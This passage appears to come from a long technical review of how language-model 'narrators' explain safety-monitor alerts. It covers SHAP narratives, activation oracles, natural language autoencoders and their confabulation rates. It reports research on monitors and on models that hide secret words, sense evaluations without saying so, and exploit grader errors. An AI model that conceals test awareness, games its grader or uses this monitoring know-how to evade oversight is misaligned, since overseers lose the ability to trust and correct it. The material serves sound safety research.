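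The two code studies differ in what the models could verify. A note about a missing check directs the model to a line of code, where it can find the check and reject the note. The label VULNERABLE and a probe score of 0.93 give it no specific line to inspect. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of warning directly. The result on assurances also matters for monitors, because a narrator that receives a low score may stop looking for harm.

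### Counting the same evidence twice

A rationale that depends on the flag can mislead an operator even if every fact in it is true. The operator starts with the odds that a conversation is harmful and updates them twice, once for the flag and once for the rationale:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(flag | harm) / P(flag | no harm) × P(rationale | flag, harm) / P(rationale | flag, no harm)

Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence appears in harmful cases than in harmless ones. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, the prior odds of harm were 1 to 9,999 and the flag's likelihood ratio was 80, so the odds after the flag were 80 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8 per cent.

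The last fraction compares flagged cases only with other flagged cases. If the narrator would write an equally damning text about a false alarm, the fraction is 1 and the probability remains 0.8 per cent. An operator who takes the text for independent confirmation counts the flag twice, because the narrator wrote the text in response to the flag. If the operator treats the text as ten times as likely in a harmful case, the odds become 800 to 9,999, a probability of about 7.4 per cent. Over the 10,079 alerts in the example, this operator would expect about 750 harmful conversations where there are 80.

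The experiment with SAFE and VULNERABLE labels shows how the ratio can be close to 1. When a label makes a model raise extra flags on flawed and sound code at nearly the same rate, those flags provide almost no information about which code is flawed.

Most narrators will fall somewhere in between. Suppose one writes a damning text for 90 per cent of correct flags and 60 per cent of false alarms. The ratio is 1.5, so a damning text raises the probability that the flag is correct from 0.8 to about 1.2 per cent. To justify a ratio of 10, the narrator would have to write such a text for only 9 per cent of false alarms. Unlike a narrator that condemns every flagged conversation, this one also writes milder texts, which accompany 10 per cent of correct flags and 40 per cent of false alarms and so lower the probability to about 0.2 per cent.

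### The narrator as a second reader

The information argument is about how the monitor works, so a rationale may still be evidence of harm. The narrator has read the conversation, and if it is better at chemistry than the probe, it may detect something the probe missed. The last likelihood ratio can then be well above 1. This can help operators, because they have limited time and few are chemists. An operator who had read the whole conversation with equal skill would gain nothing from the narrator.

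Language models can do this job to a useful degree. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model read security alerts, up to 25 of the events behind each one, and details such as the user's role and usual hours. It decided whether a human analyst should see each alert. It closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the events it saw included part of a real attack.

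The model kept about half to two thirds of the alerts that showed an attack and a tenth or less of the false ones. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of 5 to 8 for its decision to keep an alert, and even the lower end would raise the probability of an attack from the operator's 0.8 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Its decision to close an alert is weaker evidence and only about halves the odds. The test covered 114 alerts over a day and a half, and nobody should expect the same ratios for chat monitors.

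Unlike the narrator in the teacher's case, this model received information about the user beyond the text and score, and it was free to disagree with the alert. A narrator told to explain the flag has neither advantage, though a developer could supply both.

A second reader can also share the monitor's mistakes. If the probe flags harmless chemistry questions because of their topic, and the narrator also treats that topic as a sign of harm, the narrator will agree with the false alarms. The narrator might separate harmful from harmless conversations very well in ordinary traffic and still do poorly on flagged ones, which are mostly harmless conversations that look suspicious. Its likelihood ratio therefore has to be measured on flagged conversations, because a general test set could greatly overstate it.

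The details a second reader notices are evidence about the conversation, regardless of which cue affected the probe's score. Suppose the teacher had also asked how to buy the acids without the supplier keeping a record. A narrator that quoted this question would give the operator a good reason to investigate, and the operator could confirm it by reading one line. The probe might still have produced its 0.93 because of the word "oxidisers". The narrator could then truthfully write "the user asks how to avoid a purchase record", but "the monitor flagged the user's attempt to avoid a purchase record" would be a confabulation.

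## Turning feature attributions into prose

Developers can leave less to guesswork by giving the narrator feature attributions to put into sentences. Most research on this task concerns models that use tables of data to predict, for example, whether a borrower will default or a student will fail. Tables have ready-made features, like the length of a loan, so researchers can check a narrative against the attributions line by line.

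### How SHAP divides a score

The most widely used attribution method for such models is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the profit is the difference between the input's score and the average score.

Suppose a developer applies SHAP to the monitor that gave the teacher's question 0.93, and treats three phrases as the features. The developer hides some of the phrases, fills the gaps with text from ordinary conversations, and records the average score. Doing this for every combination gives eight scores (the figures are invented):

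| Phrases left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "oxidisers" | 0.65 |
| "opened bottle" | 0.15 |
| "ventilated cabinet" | 0.03 |
| "oxidisers" and "opened bottle" | 0.97 |
| "oxidisers" and "ventilated cabinet" | 0.53 |
| "opened bottle" and "ventilated cabinet" | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.93 |

With every phrase hidden, the score is the average, 0.05. The three phrases together raise it by 0.88, and SHAP divides that 0.88 among them. The effect of revealing a phrase depends on which others are already visible, so SHAP averages the effect over all six orders in which the phrases could appear. "Ventilated cabinet" comes first in two of the orders and lowers the score by 0.02. It lowers the score by 0.12 when it follows only "oxidisers", by 0.06 when it follows only "opened bottle", and by 0.04 in the two orders where it comes last. Its SHAP value is therefore:

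(−0.02 − 0.02 − 0.12 − 0.06 − 0.04 − 0.04) / 6 = −0.05

The same calculation gives +0.70 for "oxidisers" and +0.23 for "opened bottle", and the three values add up to 0.88. For n features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those features are visible. Twenty phrases have more than a million combinations, so for many models the software estimates the values from a sample of them.

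A narrator that receives these values can report that "oxidisers" accounted for most of the score, but it can't conclude from them that the word is a sign of harm. The values also depend on which conversations the developer used to calculate the average score. If the developer had used other chemistry questions, with an average score of 0.60, the values for the three phrases would have added up to only 0.33.

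### Checking a narrative against the table

Two papers from December 2024 set the pattern for later work. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrator and a grader, both based on GPT-4o. The narrator receives each feature's name, value and SHAP value, a note on the format, and a sentence about what the model predicts. For example, if a house's living area is 2,090 square feet and the SHAP value is 16,382.07, the narrator can write that the space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. Users can add a few narratives of their own to show the style they want.

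The grader rates each narrative for accuracy, completeness and similarity to the style examples, and a formula based on word count rates its length. If the grades are too low, the system can hide the narrative and show the usual chart instead. The grader's accuracy rating matched the human label on 48 of 50 test narratives. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the grader's prompt using the same 50 narratives, so this result probably overstates the grader's accuracy.

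The grader did much worse on some of the later data. In one set, about PDF files that might contain malware, it gave the narratives zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect the cause was comparative terms such as "the larger file size", which the grader could not check without figures for other files. The narrator had no such figures either, so it had no basis for these comparisons. In another set, the grader rejected a narrative that had correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of odour raised the model's estimate that it was poisonous. The style examples also lowered the narrator's average accuracy, from a perfect 4 out of 4 with no examples to 3.1 with five handwritten ones.

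Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave the checking model a simpler job:

1. A narrator receives a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values and writes about ten sentences.
2. Another language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature, it records the rank, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the score), the feature's value, and any assumption about why the feature matters.
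3. Ordinary code compares the ranks, signs and values with the table.

The language model only has to extract the narrative's claims. Code then checks them, and good writing cannot influence that check. This method caught all 60 narratives that the researchers generated from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

The code cannot check the assumptions. If a narrative about football includes the claim that fouls hurt a team's chances of an award because people dislike aggressive play, the table contains nothing to check that reason against. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore measured each assumption's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the sentence a lower probability. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42.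 But this tests plausibility, so a familiar statement scores well even if it has no connection with how the model being explained works.

### Errors in copying the table

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the most recent error rates in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models explain decisions, such as a refusal of credit, to the person affected. Each prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, along with the person's other details. Another language model extracted the claims from the resulting narratives, and its output was fully correct for 94 of the 100 narratives that the researchers checked by hand.

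| Narrator | Feature values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 per cent | 98.6 per cent | 92.4 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 per cent | 94.4 per cent | 90.6 per cent |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 per cent | 89.7 per cent | 80.5 per cent |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 per cent | 76.2 per cent | 72.8 per cent |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 per cent | 71.2 per cent | 72.5 per cent |

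Sign errors are the most serious, because they turn a point in someone's favour into a point against them. If the errors were independent, about 4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three-feature narratives would contain at least one sign error, compared with 64 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. A company that chooses a small model to save money on a large volume of alerts could get a wrong sign in most of its narratives.

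Developers can correct many of these errors automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with the worst of four batches, 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, and found errors in 31. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the errors and revise the text. By Claude's count, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. He and Martens did not look for errors that Claude had missed, so the true number may be higher.

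He and Martens lost most of this gain when they added a language model that suggested changes for better flow. Errors remained in 28 narratives at the end, and the share of correct ranks fell from 90.5 to 86.0 per cent. The added model sometimes recommended grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing a feature's sign because the true one seemed odd.

The format of the attribution matters too. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) used text descriptions of a SHAP chart whose axis the designers had flipped to make it easier for lay users. The prompt explained the change, but the language model sometimes still interpreted the colours in the usual way. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated the factual correctness of its SHAP explanations at 2.35, compared with 4.55 for fixed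 templates. The gap is very large, although the comparison covered only five SHAP explanations and the experts did not agree closely.

### Invented reasons

In 86 per cent of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, the narrator presented a helpful feature as a reason for the decision against the person. The researchers call this a plausible falsehood. The two smallest models misrepresented more than half of the helpful features in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3 per cent.

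The errors were especially clear when the table did not support the decision. For a third of the students whom the prediction model had marked for remedial classes, all three listed features pointed towards passing. Two of the narrators described strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence. A narrator told to explain a false alarm could likewise describe harmless features as signs of danger.

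Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already produced this effect on purpose. They reversed every sign in their tables, so that a table might show that scoring goals had lowered a team's chances of an award. The narrators should have reported the reversed signs, but depending on the model, they gave the original, sensible sign for 15 to 31 per cent of the features. Their usual error rate was about 4 per cent or less. The same problem appeared with unaltered tables in a study by He and Martens. In one table, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator described it as a disadvantage.

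With safety monitors, this tendency could hide faults that an operator needs to know about. Devbunova's probes, for example, reacted to the format of a prompt. An accurate attribution might reveal such a reaction, and the operator could then discount the score. If the narrator replaced that attribution with a more sensible reason, the faulty monitor would look sound.

A narrator can also copy every number correctly and still add an unfounded explanation. In the teacher's example, "The word 'oxidisers' raised the score most" restates the table. Adding "because oxidisers are used in explosives" gives a reason that the table does not contain. Some oxidisers are used in explosives, but that may have nothing to do with why the monitor reacts to the word. A checker that compares only values, signs and ranks would pass the sentence with or without the added reason.

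Developers often ask for such additions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed their narrators to suggest why each feature could have contributed. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations should describe causes and effects, because people understand a connected story better than a list. In their sample narrative, a credit model "starts by looking at" the loan amount, and the applicant's age then shifts the assessment in the opposite direction. The SHAP values behind the narrative contain no such sequence, since each one is an average over every possible order of the features. The narrative therefore describes steps that the model may never have taken.

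Quality ratings may not show whether a narrator had any evidence. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Some prompts included SHAP values, some included values from another attribution method called LIME, and the rest included neither. Two language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 4.28 with either kind of attribution and 4.24 without. Even the accuracy ratings were close, at 4.53 with SHAP, 4.57 with LIME and 4.49 with neither. Only the ratings for relevance to experts improved significantly.

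The choice of narrator mattered far more, with averages from 3.90 for Llama 3 to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. The study covered only three weeks in one household, used no human raters, and dealt with electricity use, which is easy to explain from common sense. A narrator without attributions also has fewer numbers to get wrong, so a high accuracy rating may just mean that it made few checkable claims.

### How convincing people find the narratives

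Readers like these narratives. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story" based on SHAP values. Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of their judgments, and data scientists in 77.8 per cent. The public saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could not have judged whether the story was faithful to those values.

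In one published example, the table lists a loan applicant's housing as rented, but the story says the applicant lives in their own house. Five of the 36 data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one wrote that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

The stories helped people understand the attribution. In a test with 68 people, 83.8 per cent picked the best one-sentence summary of a credit assessment after reading a story, compared with 33.8 per cent after seeing a SHAP chart. GPT-4 was instructed to end each story with a summary, which probably made this question easier. The stories also helped people predict the effect of changing two features (64.7 per cent correct, against 48.5 per cent with the chart). People's own credit decisions matched the model's 44.1 per cent of the time with either format. A good narrative can thus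 fail to help with decisions, a problem that *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) examines.

Lay readers may also prefer a less accurate narrative. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, lay participants tended to prefer the language model's SHAP explanations to the templates, even though they rated the templates slightly higher for factual correctness.

*NEURON* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a system that explains clinical predictions. The system's narratives covered features that made up 94 per cent of the total SHAP contribution. They scored 0.807 on criteria such as how well a reader could understand them, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP values. The attributions were also stable, with an average similarity of 0.96 over 30 recalculations (where 1 means identical proportions).

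### When the attribution itself is weak

All of these checks compare a narrative with the attribution and assume the attribution is correct. Angdembay (2026) tested that assumption in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, which covers systems that detect employees misusing their access, for instance by copying confidential files before leaving the company. These detectors are more like safety monitors than a credit model is, because they are language models and the explanations come from their activations.

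The detector reads a text record of one worker's day and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. The developer has fine-tuned it on the records of workers with no known misuse, so unusual days should be harder to predict. The anomaly score is the average surprisal:

score = (1/T) × Σ −log p(token | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens that count towards the score. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. An analyst reviews the most unusual days.

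The score partly reflects who the worker is. Each record begins with a profile, including the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality traits, and the profile's tokens count towards the score. Angdembay compared days when a worker misused access with the same worker's normal days. The full score separated them with an AUROC of 0.684, which rose to 0.851 when only the tokens describing behaviour counted.

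The profile was left out of the score but still influenced it, because the detector read the profile before predicting the behaviour. Angdembay replaced workers' profiles with those of other people and left the record of the workers' behaviour unchanged. The average surprisal of the same behaviour rose by 0.15, which means the detector gave each token a probability about 14 per cent lower on average. The original model, before fine-tuning, showed almost no change. A narrator that reported "unusual activity" could therefore be describing activity that was unusual only for someone with that profile.

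To explain the alerts, Angdembay used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into a large set of patterns called features. The explanation was the five features most active on days of misuse compared with other workers' days. Changing the comparison group, or giving each worker equal weight, replaced many of the five. In one dataset, the original five were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse not used to choose them, and those 14 days came from two workers. Features chosen with equal weights were active for all five workers in the dataset, but most of the evidence for them still came from one person. These results are exploratory because there were so few workers, but they show that an explanation of "insider behaviour" can describe only one or two people.

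Angdembay then removed the chosen features inside the model, using a larger dataset with 35 workers whose data had not been used to choose them. The removal made behaviour on days of misuse slightly harder to predict, which shows that the detector used the features. This means the removal raised the anomaly score, although removing the cause of an alert should lower it. Measured against a control, the effect was smaller on days of misuse than on matched normal days. The features therefore helped predict behaviour in general, and the test gave no sign that they were specific to misuse.

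Almost any change to a model's activations can affect its score, so researchers compare removing the chosen features with a control, a change that is as similar as possible but leaves those features alone. Choosing the most similar change requires a metric, a rule for how much a change in each neuron's activation counts. One standard metric counts all neurons equally, and another counts each change relative to the typical size of that neuron's activation. The two metrics can select different controls and so give different estimates of what the features do.

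Angdembay's tipping radius measures how much a result depends on that choice. It is the smallest change to the metric that should make the difference between the removal and the control disappear:

r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the measured difference, and c lists how quickly θ changes as the weight on each neuron changes. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in c. A small radius means a slightly different metric could have erased the finding.

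In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18 per cent of the distance between the two standard metrics. Moving the metric that far in the most damaging direction removed at least 58 per cent of the difference or reversed it. Random changes of the same size left most of the difference intact, so an ordinary robustness check would not have revealed the problem. The exception was a small Gemma detector, for which the metric had to move 74 or 93 per cent of the distance, depending on the starting metric.

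The explanations were not necessarily wrong in the 33 runs. A researcher can find the damaging direction only by using the result, and in most runs, switching between the two standard metrics did not change the sign of the effect. The danger is greatest when someone chooses the metric after seeing the result each would give. Only eight of the 34 runs used trained detectors, and in most of those the effects were too small or uncertain to show that the change had erased them. The main data were also simulated. Angdembay recommends that auditors fix the metric in advance and report both the tipping radius and the comparison group, but has not tested whether this helps analysts.

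If a narrator described the five features accurately, a checker like that of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues would pass the text because it matched the attribution. But the analyst would still not know whether the features had anything to do with misuse, or whether another comparison group would have produced different ones.

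## Narrators that read the model's activations

A developer can also skip the table of attributions and use an activation verbalizer, a narrator that reads the same activations h as the probe.

A verbalizer can take h as input because a language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. If the verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model, those lists are as long as h, so developers can replace one of them with h. Without further training, the copy tends to write nonsense about h, and researchers have developed two main ways to train it.

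### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions. The prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?". At each placeholder, the software adds h to the list of numbers a that is already there:

a′ = a + ‖a‖ × h / ‖h‖

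Here ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula rescales h to the length of a, so the oracle can take activations of any length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind paired activations from a chat in which the assistant was told to adopt a style or follow a rule, such as talking like a pirate, with a question about those instructions. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks. In the third, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or after it. Developers can make as many examples of this third kind as they like, because they can use any text.

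Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that kept secrets, which the oracles' training had not included. One set of 20 models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but had learned never to write it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered these in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. It also matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

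In another test, models had learned facts about invented people. The oracle had to state these facts from the models' activations on a prompt that contained only a name. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. But a narrator that read only the text could not have found the facts, because they were not in the prompt.

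The oracles were often wrong. They had not been trained to express uncertainty, so they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence for it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Most of an oracle's question-and-answer training requires examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by checking each description against the activation it came from. Their system pairs the verbalizer with a second language model, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description. Each round of training has three steps:

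1. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes an explanation z.
2. The reconstructor R receives only z and produces its own version of the activation, R(z).
3. Training adjusts R to bring R(z) closer to h, and uses reinforcement learning to make V more likely to write explanations from which R can recover h.

Both models therefore reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

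FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstruction with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and one with an FVE of 1 is perfect. The Anthropic team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require z to be true or even readable. The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which both models learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in response to a prompt to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. The verbalizer therefore learned to write text that reads like an account of a model's processing by training on another model's guesses. This stage alone produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it further.

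The two models could have developed a private code that looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Generating these explanations for every message would take too much compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the team found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A narrator would have to run the verbalizer only on selected parts of flagged conversations.

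### What the explanations have uncovered

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt's first plausible cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

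The autoencoder also detected signs that Claude was treating a conversation as a test when Claude had not said so in its text. The researchers sampled explanations at 50 tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to a test. They counted 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its text. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share counted or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several differences were within the noise. Pushing Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the share in the expected direction.

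These figures are useful for comparisons but are not probabilities. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed less suspicion than Claude's own text, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the passage where Claude expressed it.

Edited explanations can be used to change what the model does. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The setup was fragile, since small changes to the prompt also altered the answers, but the result shows that the explanation's wording corresponded to something that affected Claude's choice.

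In an audit, AI agents with an autoencoder investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known errors in the model that graded its answers during training. The agents could identify this root cause without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible.

All of these successes concern a model's own behaviour, and the reasons for that behaviour are often missing from its text. So a verbalizer could be most useful to an operator when a monitor flags an AI agent for deceiving its users or evading a test. The teacher's alert instead concerns what the user wants, and the monitored model's only evidence about this user is the conversation, which any narrator can read.

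### Information that is not in the text

A verbalizer can also give a right answer without extracting any information about the model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained verbalizer given only activations with an ordinary copy of the same model given only the original text. Both answered questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, each averaged 64 per cent. With Ministral, the copy given the text averaged 68 per cent and the verbalizer 61.

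The researchers then trained a separate model to recover the original text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This method again averaged about 64 per cent. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score by working out what the conversation said and answering from that.

To remove this shortcut, Li and colleagues trained the monitored model, but not the verbalizer, on invented facts about invented people. The verbalizer got none of them right. When they instead trained only the verbalizer on the facts, it gave 12 to 45 per cent of them correctly, although the model it was supposed to describe had not been trained on them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a verbalizer that reported only information from the monitored model would have had no basis for giving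 them.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained their 14 and 35 per cent on a similar test, with broader training and different models. Verbalizers can evidently extract some information that is not in the text, but far from reliably. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model it was investigating, so it had some of the same knowledge in its own weights. The source of an answer may not matter to an auditor, but it should matter to an operator who wants to know what was in a particular activation.

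*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in released oracles, which could often answer by paraphrasing text near the activation. Many of their answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and they invented details when pressed to be specific. In the longer post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4 per cent of the answers in one set of tests were generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that training oracles on the monitored model's own outputs, and on questions that can't be answered by paraphrasing, modestly reduced both vagueness and invention.

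Oracles can also learn blind spots. In the clearest case reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), oracles named a hidden word only 35 per cent of the time when they were trained on the model hiding it, compared with 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original model.

When an oracle is used to explain an alert, the question itself can be a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and asked one about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. It invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They argue that a question gives an oracle something to build a false answer around, whereas an autoencoder isn't asked one. Asking an oracle whether the teacher's activations show an intention to stockpile chemicals would introduce the suspicion, just as showing a narrator the flag would.

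### Confabulated details

Autoencoders confabulate. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the Anthropic team's verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text did not mention. Across many texts, claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared only once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and give little weight to a single detail.

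In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the text the monitored model had read. The text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims.

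The explanations were still informative. Another language model, which saw only the explanation, correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the text. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. One example shows how an explanation can be informative despite false details. The text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but it supplied three names that were all wrong.

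The 76 to 93 per cent figure may overstate the rate of errors about the model itself. The check tested only whether the preceding text supported each claim, so it could have counted a correct statement about the model's processing as unsupported. But nobody could verify such statements in this test, and a high error rate for the claims that are easiest to check gives little reason to trust the others.

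The two teams disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased with the FVE. They attribute this to the loss, which rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. The share of unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with the standard method but still high, at 61 to 73 per cent, and the explanations remained about as useful.

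An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï (2026) discusses in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows that a good reconstruction proves little about the explanation behind it. They taught one verbalizer to write implausible claims and then trained it in the usual way. Its reconstruction score (FVE) reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal verbalizer, but a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the normal verbalizer's.

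In the teacher's case, an operator could reasonably give some weight to an explanation that mentioned chemical storage at many successive tokens. A single mention of "precursors" would deserve almost no weight, because these systems produce related but false details of that kind.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

An explanation can be distinctive enough to identify its activation without being accurate. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an earlier system with a similar design, built by Chalnev. The system turned each of 1,000 activations into a description and then back into an activation, and in 95.7 per cent of cases the nearest match was the original. Linear probes nevertheless classified the same activations better than a language model that read the descriptions. Chalnev takes the 95.7 per cent mainly as evidence that the cycle works, and advises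 training a probe when the question is known in advance. With a safety alert, the question is known and the probe has already answered it, so the verbalizer is needed only to explain the answer.

Denamganaï tested identification and accuracy separately, using a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and Denamganaï checked which was closest to the real one. The original explanation's activation was closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in the original, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original's activation was closer than those of the altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 47.1 to 72.8 that includes chance.

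The reconstructor's error depended more on wording than on whether the claims were true. Altering one claim increased the error, measured as the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2 per cent figure comes from only 35 conversations, and the test treated the original explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model were unsupported. If many of the original claims were false, some comparisons were between two false claims, and no method could have chosen correctly. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, so it doesn't show whether explanations are any better at describing what the model plans or intends.

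A summary of the conversation would be enough to win all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï cites Anurin's conclusion that the released autoencoders act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for another model, though less well. An operator who already has the conversation gains little from a summary of it with invented details.

### From a description to the probe's reason

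Suppose that a future verbalizer makes no mistakes and lists everything in h. The operator would still not know why the probe fired. We can write h as a sum of the properties in the description, where each property has a direction d and a strength c:

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

The number that the probe passes to its sigmoid is then:

w · h + b = c₁(w · d₁) + c₂(w · d₂) + … + b

A perfect description would name the properties and could give their strengths. But how much each one counts towards the score also depends on w · d, and the verbalizer never receives the probe's weights w. The invented figures below show two probes that read the same activation from the teacher's conversation:

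| Part of the sum | One probe | Another probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +3.00 | +0.20 |
| Storage | +0.40 | +2.90 |
| A school setting | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| The constant b | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Total | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The verbalizer would write the same description for both probes, although the first responded mainly to the topic and the second to storage. Like a narrator given only the text and the score, the verbalizer lacks information about why the probe responded, but it is missing only w.

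Real verbalizers may also omit the property that moved the score. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries. If the variance were spread evenly over 3,584 directions, the direction a probe reads would account for about 0.03 per cent of it. Leaving that direction out of an explanation would then lower the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by only about 0.0003. Actual variance is uneven, so the loss could be larger or smaller, but a high FVE does not guarantee that the explanation captures the probe's direction.

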